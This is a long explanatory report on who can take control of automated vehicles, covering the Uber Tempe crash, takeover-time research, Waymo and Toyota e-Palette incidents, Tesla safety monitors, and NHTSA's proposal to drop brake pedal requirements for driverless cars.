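The other part of a lock is the check on who may open it. A mode switch, such as the "operator presence" button on the Las Vegas shuttle's controller, gives manual control to whoever presses it. A code, a key or a call to staff restricts control to particular people. Adding checks makes it less likely that a stranger will drive off, but it also makes legitimate users wait longer.

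### Waymo's Jaguar, the Tensor Robocar and a low-speed shuttle

Designers combine these parts differently depending on who will be on board. The table compares the Level 3 car with three Level 4 designs: Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE, a robotaxi that still has a steering wheel; the Robocar, which the Californian company Tensor plans to sell to private buyers; and a shuttle built to ISO 22737.

| Vehicle | Access to the controls | Failure it prevents | Failure it can create |
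|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 car | Always live, with thresholds | A car that will not yield to its driver | Accidental takeover, or release to someone who is looking at the road but has not understood it |
| Waymo's Jaguar | In place, but staff must authorise manual mode | A passenger or thief driving the car | A lock that stays shut when nobody can reach the staff |
| Tensor Robocar | Folded away during Level 4 driving | Accidental contact with the controls | Mode confusion, or a wheel that does not come out |
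| ISO 22737 shuttle | Emergency stop only | A passenger taking over, or a restart before anyone has checked | A shuttle stuck where it stopped |

According to Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), the Jaguar's gear selector and parking brake do not respond to anyone in the car in autonomous mode, and the start-stop button will not turn the car off. Pressing one of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel starts a call with Waymo's staff, who decide whether to authorise manual mode. The guide is for police and fire crews, and passengers have no equivalent way to take control. Waymo bars them from the driver's seat and tells them not to touch the wheel, pedals or gear selector, which it monitors.

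A passenger who grabs the wheel of a Waymo should not gain control of the steering. According to InsideEVs' *‘Resisting The Urge’*, the car responds to interference by bringing the ride to a safe stop. Grabbing the wheel therefore acts more like an emergency stop, whereas in a Level 3 car it hands over the steering. This makes sense for a vehicle whose passengers may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive. Deliberate interference is also a real risk. Motor1's *Man Climbs Into Waymo’s Driver’s Seat. Then He Gets A Call* cites newspaper reports of people who got into the driver's seat and tried to speed off.

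The drawback is that manual driving then depends on a phone link and on power. If the call does not go through, even a capable adult in the car cannot unlock manual mode. The gear selector and parking brake also need the car's 12-volt supply, so a car with a dead battery may not move even after staff have authorised manual mode.

People can also be confused about which mode the car is in. Waymo's guide tells crews to confirm the change to manual mode by trying to shift gear or to turn the car on or off, because the car responds only in that mode. The test is reliable in principle, but someone who is unsure of the mode has to operate a control that may take effect.

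Tensor's car has to suit an owner who sometimes wants to drive. Production began in Vietnam on 28 November 2026, and the first deliveries are due in the United Arab Emirates in early 2027, according to 快科技's *8颗英伟达芯片+5激光雷达！美国L4级自动驾驶汽车在越南量产* (2026). The wheel and pedals can fold away where Level 4 driving is approved. Elsewhere, the owner drives manually or uses a Level 2 system. The wheel also comes out whenever the driver wants to take control, according to New Atlas.

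Car Design News' *Tensor Robocar*, an interview with Tensor's chief operating officer, Jewel Li, presents the company's main principle as keeping the human in ultimate control. When the wheel is folded away, however, the owner can take control only after a delay. If the wheel took 10 seconds to come out, the figure for BYD's car, the Robocar would travel 139 m at 50 km/h before the owner could steer. The owner could take over for the rest of the trip, but not quickly enough to swerve around a child.

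Airbags complicate the change further because the driver's airbag normally sits in the centre of the steering wheel. IMPO's *World's First Retractable Steering Wheel Maximizes Comfort in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Tensor developed its wheel with Autoliv, a maker of airbags and seat belts, and that the airbag system adapts when the wheel is retracted. The designers also have to protect the person in the seat while the wheel is halfway out.

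The greatest risk of confusion is at the edge of the approved area. The owner may sleep inside it but has to watch the road outside it when the Level 2 system is on, even though the car may steer and brake in much the same way. The wheel is a helpful cue when folded, since that can only mean Level 4, but an extended wheel could mean manual driving, Level 2 or possibly Level 4 with the wheel left out. UN Regulation No. 157 bans lane keeping systems from switching automatically into Level 2, and the same rule would be valuable here too. If the owner is asleep when the car reaches the boundary, the car should stop inside the approved area instead of extending the wheel.

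快科技 also reports that owners will be able to earn money by letting the car carry passengers when they are not using it. The car would need to distinguish an owner from a paying passenger before extending the wheel. A folding mechanism alone cannot do that, so Tensor would also need something like Waymo's authorisation or an access code.

### Shuttles that hand over only at a standstill

ISO 22737 (ISO, 2021), a standard for low-speed automated driving, covers Level 4 vehicles that travel at up to 32 km/h on predefined routes. Unlike UN Regulation No. 157, it gives the people on board no driving role. The dispatcher, usually a remote operator or control centre, starts and ends automated driving. A passenger can only request an emergency stop.

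The standard describes the system as a set of states. When off, it does none of the driving. In standby, it stays still and checks that conditions are within its ODD. When active, it is driving, making an emergency stop, carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, or waiting in a minimal risk condition. To move from standby to driving, it needs suitable conditions, a command from the dispatcher and a working data recorder. UN Regulation No. 157 also requires a working recorder before the driver can activate a lane keeping system. The recording helps investigators establish later who was driving.

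The shuttle begins a minimal risk manoeuvre if it meets a hazard it can't handle, develops a relevant fault, is about to leave its ODD, or loses a safety-critical data link. It also does so if the dispatcher does not give a required confirmation that it is safe to proceed. It issues no transition demand and does not wait ten seconds, because nobody on board has a duty to respond.

Once the shuttle has stopped, for a passenger or a fault, the dispatcher has to confirm before it can return to standby. This prevents the kind of second movement that injured the pedestrian in the 2023 Cruise crash, as long as the dispatcher can see what is around and beneath the vehicle. But a passenger who presses the stop button by mistake can strand everyone until the dispatcher answers. Hard braking can also injure passengers, as it did on the EasyMile shuttle, so designers have to protect the button from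 accidental knocks while keeping it easy to find.

The confirmation step would not have suited the collision on South 6th Street in Las Vegas, where a dispatcher would have had 11 seconds before the impact to notice the alert, look at the cameras, recognise that staying still was dangerous, and confirm. Even then, the shuttle would only have been in standby, where it must stay still until it receives another command.

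ISO allows makers of dual-mode vehicles to use the standard, but the standard's diagram has no state in which a person aboard drives. Manual driving fits only the off state, because in standby the system must keep the shuttle stationary. An attendant who wanted to steer around a parked van would therefore have to wait for the dispatcher to end automated driving and for the system to switch off. This prevents a handover to an unprepared person at speed, but it also makes switching to manual driving slow.

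In ISO's draft *Intelligent transport systems* (2020), the dispatcher's command to disengage takes the system straight from driving to standby. The draft does not list a standstill as a condition for that change, although a shuttle in standby must be stationary. If the draft is followed literally, a command sent at 30 km/h would take the system out of its driving state while the shuttle was still rolling. The maker has to add a step in which the ADS brakes to a halt before it stops driving.

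## Do people on board intervene in time, and do they make things better?

Taking control helps only if the person has noticed the danger and responds better than the ADS would have. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had a safety driver and working controls, but the driver did not brake until after the impact. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car and the driver did.

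### Tempe, 2018

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected the pedestrian from roughly 107 m away. The ADS never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross the road outside marked crossings. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as stationary or as traffic moving along the next lane.

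| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Already looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object partly in its lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and withholds emergency braking for one second | Looks up at about this time |
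| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

Uber added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It gave the ADS time to check the hazard and the driver time to act, but the ADS did not alert the driver when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the ADS slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

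A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that even without the delay, if the ADS had kept to its limit on how fast braking could build up, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at 30 mph (48 km/h) or more, compared with the actual 39 mph (63 km/h). With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph (32 km/h). To avoid the collision altogether, the ADS needed to recognise the danger sooner.

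Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the ADS was engaged. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, also found that the standard car could avoid a dummy pedestrian or slow down substantially before hitting it.

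The safety driver was watching a phone, which was streaming a television programme, instead of the road. The driver looked down towards it for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. On the previous lap, one glance on the same stretch of road lasted 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

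The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors, and linked both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber rarely reviewed footage from its driver-facing cameras, though its occasional checks over the previous year had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. In autumn 2017, it had also cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars.

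Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December, with these changes:

- Each car carried two people, and the one at the wheel drove for no more than four hours per shift.
- A camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds, and alerted a supervisor.
- The Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and the ADS no longer delayed its own.
- The maximum test speed fell from 45 to 25 mph (72 to 40 km/h).

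Uber sold the division to Aurora, another developer of automated driving, in a deal announced in 2020.

### How long a takeover takes

Experiments suggest that drivers often need most of the two to four seconds that the NTSB estimated. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from systems at Level 2 or above. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the means in individual experimental conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20.

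Non-driving tasks explain some of this spread. Zhang and colleagues found that people took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster in urgent situations, when they had already practised a takeover, and when an alert used sound or vibration. Age had no consistent effect. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time*, a meta-analysis of 42 papers, separates tasks by their visual, auditory, physical and mental demands. This is more useful than a single category of "distraction" because a podcast leaves a driver's eyes and hands free, while texting occupies both.

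*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links takeover alerts to 64.7 percent shorter takeover times. Safety drivers often get no alert, because an ADS cannot warn them about a mistake it has not detected. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The mean takeover time is a poor design target because many drivers take longer. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) points out that the analysis of 129 studies used each study's mean, so some participants could have been much slower, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The participants also knew they were in an experiment.

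Suppose individual takeover times have a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If a car allowed 2.7 seconds, about 40 percent of drivers would take over too late. To give 99 percent of drivers enough time, it would have to allow 7.9 seconds. Even with the ten seconds that a Level 3 car normally waits after a transition demand, nearly 3 in 1,000 would take longer.

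Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times tend to be more spread out when the mean is higher. If using a phone raised the mean in this example to 4 seconds and widened the spread in proportion, 99 percent of drivers would need up to 11.7 seconds. A designer would have to allow almost four more seconds, even though the average driver would be only 1.3 seconds slower.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, warns that giving drivers too much time to take over can reduce their alertness. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* argues that reaction time alone is a poor measure of how well someone drives after taking over, since they also need time to steady the car. A driver who grabs the wheel within a second but swerves into another lane would still score well on reaction time.

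### Staying attentive when nothing happens

Takeover experiments usually measure what happens once there is a reason to act, but a safety driver may have to watch for hours without one. People who supervise a reliable system tend to monitor it less carefully, a problem known as automation complacency. The NTSB cites evidence of it from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures when the failures are rare, so a safety driver can become less reliable as the ADS improves.

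Suppose an ADS makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 miles and the safety driver catches 95 percent of these errors. One error then goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. If engineers make the errors ten times rarer, a driver averaging 25 mph would encounter one only every 400 hours, or about ten working weeks. If the driver then caught fewer than half of them, the supervised car would be more dangerous than it was before the ADS improved.

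Uber's later precautions address part of this problem. Shorter shifts reduce fatigue, and a camera can detect that someone is looking at a phone. But a driver can look at the road without paying attention, and a camera that tracks only gaze would not detect this.

### Two Waymo test crashes in 2018

In June 2018, a Waymo test minivan crashed into the median of a freeway in Mountain View, California. The safety driver, who was alone in the vehicle, had apparently fallen asleep after about an hour and switched off the ADS by touching the accelerator, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, which drew on reporting by The Information. The driver did not respond to a bell that signalled manual mode or to another audio alert. The crash injured nobody, and Waymo began putting two safety drivers in its cars on night shifts.

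Nobody was driving when the Waymo minivan left its lane, because the driver had dozed off and switched off the ADS by pressing the accelerator. Waymo told California's regulator that the driver had switched off the automation and "let the vehicle drift out of its lane", according to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June*, which could equally describe a driver who took over on purpose. If the accelerator had not switched off the ADS, the minivan would probably have stayed in its lane. UN Regulation No. 157 guards against this in Level 3 cars by requiring the system to keep steering if someone presses the accelerator without holding the wheel.

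On 19 October 2018, another Waymo safety driver was awake and reacted quickly, but collided with a motorcyclist. The car was travelling at 21 mph (34 km/h) in the middle of three lanes on a Mountain View street when a car to its left began to move across to avoid a lorry. The driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and started moving into the right-hand lane, according to Waymo's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018). A motorcyclist travelling at 28 mph (45 km/h) had just entered that lane to overtake. The vehicles collided at the Waymo's right rear corner, and the motorcyclist went to hospital.

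This time a person was driving, so the question is whether the ADS would have done better. Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the ADS had been tracking both vehicles and that, in a simulation, it avoided a collision by slowing down and moving slightly within its lane. This is plausible, because the ADS could monitor every direction at once and the driver had not seen the motorcyclist. But Waymo ran the simulation itself, and it had a clear interest in showing that the human had made the mistake, as it won permission to test without drivers in California within days of the crash.

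### The e-Palette collision in Tokyo, 2021

On 26 August 2021, a Toyota e-Palette bus collided with Aramitsu Kitazono, a judo athlete with impaired vision, on a pedestrian crossing in the Paralympic village. His injuries were minor, but he had to miss his event, according to BBC's *Tokyo 2020*. According to an early report in Electrek, *Toyota suspends all self-driving vehicles at Paralympic Games after collision with athlete* (2021), the operator was turning the bus manually with a joystick.

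The official investigation contradicts this. Japan's Automated Vehicle Accident Investigation Committee (2023), in *自動運転車事故調査報告書*, found that the bus was operating at Level 2 and steering itself. In the mode it was using, the operator could start, slow or stop the bus, but could not steer it or control its acceleration. The committee timed events from the moment the bus came to rest:

- 9.1 seconds before, the bus had almost stopped for the crossing when the operator pressed "GO".
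- About 4 seconds before, Kitazono turned towards the crossing as the bus entered it.
- 2.2 seconds before, the operator pressed "SLOW DOWN", but the bus took about 0.6 seconds to begin slowing.
- 1.3 seconds before, the sensors detected Kitazono within 50 cm and the system started normal braking. It switched to emergency braking 0.3 seconds later.
- 0.85 seconds after the bus had stopped, the operator pressed the emergency stop.

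Pressing "GO" also made the bus less cautious. Before that, it would brake for people on the pavement beside the crossing. Afterwards, it ignored that area, so that someone standing there who did not intend to cross could not hold up the bus indefinitely. Toyota relied on the operator to predict who would step out. Kitazono was still on the pavement, and the system did not brake for him until he was right beside the bus.

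The committee estimated that the operator reacted about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds late, after allowing for a normal reaction time. This was although Toyota required about 33 hours of driving training at its own facility, as well as classroom and on-site training, and the operator had looked towards Kitazono about five seconds before the bus stopped. A guard at the crossing was signalling for pedestrians to wait, which may have led the operator to expect Kitazono to wait. The guard's employer believed that buses had priority, while Toyota and the organisers believed that pedestrians did.

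The operator's emergency stop came too late to affect the collision, according to the committee's log. It also cut all power to the bus, which erased detailed sensor data that the system had not yet saved. Toyota (2021) wrote that the operator "also applied the emergency brakes" and that the collision happened before the bus had completely stopped. Both statements are true, but together they suggest that the emergency stop came before the impact.

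Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the operator. Tokyo police referred the operator to prosecutors on suspicion of negligent driving and found no problem with the vehicle's functions or structure, according to Jiji Press (2022). The committee, which does not assign blame, identified several contributing causes, including poor planning for the crossing. It also thought the limited controls might have affected the operator's response, but could not interview the operator to find out. Like the attendant in Las Vegas, the operator could stop the vehicle but could not immediately steer it.

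Toyota responded by giving operators manual control of acceleration and braking, and the organisers added more guides. Toyota had originally presented the bus as a Level 4 vehicle with a safety operator on board. The committee suggested this may have confused the people involved, since at Level 2 the operator is responsible for watching the road throughout.

### Counting the crashes that people prevent

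These cases show how supervision can fail, but not how often it works, because a crash that someone prevents leaves no damage to investigate. Toyota's operators pressed the emergency stop 45 times in the village between 7 July and 26 August 2021. The total does not show how many of those presses, if any, prevented an injury or were unnecessary.

To tell whether a person prevented a crash, investigators have to estimate what would have happened if that person had done nothing. Waymo runs a simulation after each disengagement to see how its ADS would have responded, according to Government Technology's *In Waymo Self-Driving Car Crash, Human Driver Was at Fault*. The result depends on how the simulated drivers and pedestrians react. If the ADS had braked for the merging car in October 2018, for instance, the motorcyclist might have sped up, slowed down or changed lanes. Testing a range of plausible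 reactions, as Volvo did with the pedestrian's movements in Tempe, shows the uncertainty better than a single replay.

California's annual disengagement reports have been the best-known public record of interventions. The state defined a disengagement as switching off the automation because of a detected failure, or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Companies reported each one, along with the distance their cars had driven in automated mode. But these reports leave out much of what is needed to judge a supervisor:

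- They omit dangers that the driver missed, unless the ADS disengaged for another reason.
- They do not establish whether a crash would have happened without the intervention.
- They do not adjust for how difficult the roads were or how cautious each company told its drivers to be.

Suppose one company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt. They disengage 100 times and prevent two crashes. Another company's drivers wait longer, disengage ten times and prevent one crash, but fail to prevent another. The second company would have a much better disengagement rate but a worse safety record.

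Companies can gather more useful information than this. Uber asked its drivers to label each disengagement as "Critical", for a potentially hazardous situation, or "Autonomy", for ADS behaviour that was odd but not dangerous. But these labels recorded only the driver's opinion. The October 2018 takeover would have looked like a sensible response to a real hazard if the motorcyclist had not been there.

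Crash reports can also obscure the driver's role. Waymo (2024) described a crash in which an oncoming SUV hit one of its stationary cars. The test driver had switched to manual mode just before impact, so the company reported that its ADS was not engaged. In a San Francisco crash in June 2026, the test driver took over, braked and steered away before the collision, but NHTSA (2026) lists the ADS as engaged. NHTSA's reporting rules cover any crash in which the ADS was active during the previous 30 seconds, which probably explains the difference. Comparisons of crashes in automated and manual mode therefore need to account for when the driver took over, as well as the listed mode.

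### Tesla's safety monitors

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee called a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. The monitor could make the car stop or pull over but was not in position to steer or use the pedals. This role was closer to a shuttle attendant's than to a conventional safety driver's. Tesla later put monitors in the driver's seat for trips that used freeways, where stopping in the lane is more dangerous.

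The company has since started to phase out monitors. Elon Musk, its chief executive, announced in January 2026 that some Austin rides no longer had one in the car. The Cybercab, which entered service there in September, has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals for a monitor to use.

Crash reports alone cannot show how much these monitors helped, because they omit any collisions that a monitor prevented by stopping the car. A detailed narrative could at least show whether the monitor acted before a collision, but Tesla had NHTSA withhold the narratives in its 2025 reports as confidential business information. Analysts would also need the number of miles driven with and without monitors. IIHS, a road safety research group funded by US insurers, notes that no national rule requires companies to report their mileage, and that companies other than Waymo publish little or none.

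Mileage alone would not show whether monitors help, because a company is likely to remove them first where its cars already perform well. The unmonitored cars could then have fewer crashes even if monitors were useful. A fair comparison would run the same software on similar roads, at similar times, with and without a monitor. If monitors cut the crash rate from four to two per million miles, a study would need roughly 12 million miles in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

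## Is a vehicle safer with or without controls for the people inside?

Unlike safety drivers and attendants, passengers in a driverless car have no training and no duty to watch the road, and they may be asleep, drunk or too young to drive. US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 135 requires a brake pedal in every passenger car. On 26 June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop that requirement for vehicles that people are never meant to drive.

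### What NHTSA proposes

The 1995 standard requires a foot pedal for the service brakes, which slow the car in ordinary driving, and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. NHTSA (2019) asked for public comment on standards that assume such controls, and seven years later it proposed to change this one.

Under the proposal, these requirements would apply only to vehicles with manually operated driving controls. A robotaxi that keeps its wheel and pedals, such as Waymo's Jaguar, would still have to meet all of them. NHTSA expects the change to cut costs "without detriment to vehicle safety".

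One argument against controls is that a pedal can be dangerous in a car with no driver. Sidley Austin's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a passenger could press it by accident and override the ADS. Someone stretching out a leg on a motorway, for example, might stop the car in front of traffic that had no reason to expect it. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that a passenger could also press the pedal on purpose.

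This danger exists only if the pedal works. A maker could disable the pedal in software during automated driving, as Waymo does with its gear selector. But a passenger who stamped on a disabled pedal in an emergency would lose time before trying anything else, and this design would probably not satisfy a standard that requires the pedal to operate the brakes.

A car without a brake pedal would need on-board equipment that can brake without a signal from outside. Otherwise, losing the data link would leave the car unable to stop. Remote staff could still send a stop command as a supplement.

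The stopping distances would not change. In the standard's basic test, a car with cold brakes must stop from 100 km/h within 70 m. At lower test speeds, the limit in metres is:

0.10V + 0.0060V²

Here V is the speed in km/h. The formula is equivalent to allowing 0.36 seconds for the brakes to take effect, followed by steady braking at about 6.4 m/s². In a car with a brake pedal, the measurement starts when a foot applies force to it. In a car without one, the measurement would start when the ADS transmits the electronic braking command. Crowell reports that NHTSA considers the two starting points equivalent.

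The two tests are equivalent as tests of the brakes, but neither includes the time taken to decide to brake. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 m for every second that its ADS delays braking. Uber's test car in Tempe had working brakes, but its ADS withheld emergency braking for one second. NHTSA, as quoted by Sidley, acknowledges that the proposal does not cover whether a car brakes "appropriately given a specific driving scenario". The agency is developing separate requirements for that, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*.

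The proposal would also require the brake warning light to be visible from every seat. NHTSA reasons that passengers need this information to decide whether and how to use the vehicle. That works well before a trip, when a passenger can refuse to get in. If the light comes on at 60 km/h, however, the passenger learns that the brakes have a fault, but the standard does not require the maker to provide any control for the passenger to use.

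The parking brake would no longer have to work by friction, a requirement that dates from when it doubled as an emergency brake. It would still have to hold the car on a 20 percent slope for five minutes and stay engaged by mechanical means alone, so that a car without power does not roll away. In many older cars, a front-seat passenger could pull the handbrake if the driver collapsed, but a driverless car built to the new rule would not need an equivalent control.

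NHTSA (2026) moved the comment deadline from 27 July to 26 August at the request of the law firm Varnum. The proposal was still pending on 30 July, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), and NHTSA appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. The pedal requirement remains in force until a final rule takes effect, although makers can apply for exemptions, as Zoox did. The proposed change would also suit Tesla's Cybercab, according to Carscoops' *The Feds Could Soon Clear The Way For A Tesla* (2026).

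### Objections from vehicle administrators and unions

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the officials who license drivers, register vehicles and enforce vehicle law in the United States and Canada, wants vehicles to keep manual brakes. AAMVA (2026) told NHTSA that manual brakes are "critical for passenger and first-responder emergency use", especially when a vehicle has stopped working. It also asked the agency to settle how the on-board brakes and any passenger stop control will work together before it removes the pedal. It agrees with NHTSA that remote commands should never be the only way to brake.

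AAMVA's strongest argument is about timing. If NHTSA removes the pedal first, for years the brake standard may give passengers no way to stop a driverless car. Its case for the pedal itself is weaker. The letter cites no instance of a passenger preventing harm with one. A pedal can also be reached from only one seat, and in Zoox's robotaxi, where four passengers face inwards, the person nearest the pedal might have their back to the road. Police and fire crews often have to move a stopped vehicle, which a brake pedal alone doesn't let them do.

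The AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department (TTD), a federation of transport unions, asked NHTSA to withdraw the proposal. TTD (2026) argues that the agency should set enforceable safety standards for automated driving before it changes rules to accommodate the technology. As evidence, TTD quotes NHTSA's letter of 8 July 2026 to developers, which described driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

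Those serious incidents don't show that a pedal would help. Waymo's cars have pedals, but nobody was in a position to use them when the cars drove into closed freeway lanes. The evidence supports a performance standard for the ADS, which NHTSA says it is working on, more than it supports keeping the pedal. TTD also represents transit workers and wants human operators to remain on automated public transport, so its interest goes beyond the brake standard.

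NHTSA has left the main question open, writing in a footnote that it "is taking no position at this time" on how a passenger should be able to make the vehicle stop, or how the ADS should respond. Sidley reports that the agency will rely on its power to act against safety defects for now, and later on ADS performance standards. AAMVA notes that under the proposal, a passenger's stop control would not count as part of the service brake or the parking brake. The brake standard would therefore not require makers to fit one, or include tests for it if they did.

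It is reasonable to argue for waiting to write a detailed rule, because nobody yet knows which design works best and the rule could lock in a poor one. But NHTSA usually uses its defect powers after a problem has appeared, and in the meantime each company can choose its own control and where to put it. At 50 km/h, a passenger who spends five seconds looking for the button travels 69 m before pressing it.

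AAMVA and TTD both dated their letters 26 August, the last day for comments, so developers had no time to reply within the comment period. No developer appears to have replied publicly since. But the industry had published its views on passenger stops years earlier.

### A brake pedal, an emergency stop and a "pull over" request

In June 2019, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, recommended in *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* that every commercial robotaxi have an emergency stop that passengers can always reach. Passengers might need it during a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers, an earthquake or a bridge collapse, for example. All of these can happen while the ADS is working properly, so better automated driving would not remove the need for a stop control.

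In 2020, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), another industry body, recommended an emergency stop, an emergency call, or both. It wanted these to be noticeably different from ordinary trip changes, according to the American National Standards Institute's newsletter (ANSI, 2020). An emergency stop brings the vehicle to a controlled halt, and the operator's staff may then restart it. In an emergency call, staff speak to the passenger and can then reroute the vehicle or have it pull over, as WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* explains. A call suits a passenger who feels ill and needs a hospital, but it depends on a data link and on someone answering.

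The table compares three controls in a car travelling at 50 km/h. The distances are illustrative and exclude the time a passenger takes to notice the danger. They are based on a pedal that brakes at 6 m/s² and an emergency stop that brakes at 3 m/s² after the passenger takes one second to lift a cover and press the button. For the request, they are based on the car driving to a free space 200 m ahead at an average speed of 30 km/h.

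| Control | Speed of effect | Scope for misuse | Where the vehicle ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | 16 m, in just over 2 seconds | High, since a foot can press it without any decision to stop | In its lane |
| Emergency stop | 46 m, in under 6 seconds | Moderate, since a cover prevents knocks but not pranks | At the roadside if there is space at once, otherwise in its lane |
| "Pull over" request | 200 m, in 24 seconds | Frequent but mostly harmless, since the car stops gently out of traffic | In a space the ADS has chosen |

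The pedal's advantage is greatest when a collision is seconds away, but few passengers would be able to use it then. Drivers in takeover experiments needed 2.7 seconds on average to take over, even though they were in the driver's seat, knew they might have to act and often had an alert. A car at 50 km/h travels 38 m in that time. A passenger reading in the back would usually take longer, if they noticed the danger at all.

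Passengers are more likely to help in emergencies that develop slowly. They might smell smoke, see that the car is heading for a flooded underpass, or feel a bump that the ADS has misinterpreted. In those cases, the extra 30 m the car travels when a passenger uses a button usually matters less than whether the passenger can find the button and whether the ADS does what the passenger intended.

The right response to the button also depends on why someone pressed it. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommends that the vehicle look for an immediately available space out of traffic, and stop in its lane only if there isn't one. This is sensible for a fire on a busy road, because the passengers will need to get out. It would be dangerous if a passenger pressed the button because a pedestrian was under the car, since the ADS might pull over, as in the 2023 Cruise crash. A press after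 a suspected impact, or while the car is stationary, should therefore keep the car still.

Designers also have to decide whether the button applies the brakes directly, as on the Las Vegas shuttle, or sends a request to the ADS, which continues to watch the surroundings and chooses how to stop, as in the consortium's design. A direct button still works if the ADS has misjudged the situation, but it may stop the car on a level crossing. If the button sends a request, the ADS can avoid stopping there as long as it recognises the crossing, but the passenger has to rely on a system they may have good reason to distrust. A maker could combine the two by giving the ADS a few seconds to choose where to stop and then applying the brakes regardless.

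Edward Straub, the AVSC's executive director, compared passenger stops with the emergency controls in a lift, where people understand that they can stop the lift and ask for help but can't control it. The comparison explains the passenger's role well, but it understates the risk of stopping, because no other traffic uses a lift shaft. Trains are a closer match. On many modern trains, the driver can delay a stop that a passenger has requested until the train has left a tunnel.

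Measures that deter misuse tend to make a control harder to use in an emergency. The consortium suggests warning labels, careful placement and buttons that need two motions. But a cover that keeps a toddler from pressing a button may also stop someone with weak hands, and a button high on the wall may be out of reach for a wheelchair user. The consortium lists accessibility as a point for developers to consider, but leaves the choice of deterrents to further research. It also does not say whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop. Cancelling would limit the harm from a mistaken press, but would also let an attacker cancel a stop that a victim had triggered to get help.

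Another reason the AVSC gives for these features is that they can build public trust by giving passengers some control. They may well do so, but a control that makes people feel safe could still cause more injuries than it prevents.

### How a safety case would decide

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated ODD. A safety case for a car without a pedal would have to show that passengers and other road users are acceptably safe, and that whatever replaces the pedal works. Three standards cover different parts of that argument.

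ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) deals with faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. These ratings determine whether the hazard needs an integrity level and, if so, which one, from A to D, with D the most demanding.

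If a fault stops the ADS from braking in a common situation where the harm could be fatal, the hazard is rated B when at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, C when at least 90 percent but fewer than 99 percent could, and D when fewer than 90 percent could. A driver watching the road with a foot near the pedal might justify one of the lower ratings. A passenger with no duty to watch would not, so fitting a pedal for passengers would give the maker no good reason to build a less reliable braking system.

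At level D, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. A fleet of 4,000 cars running 15 hours a day covers about 22 million hours a year, so if its systems just met the target, the fleet would have one such failure roughly every four and a half years. At level C, where the target is ten times looser, it would have about two a year.

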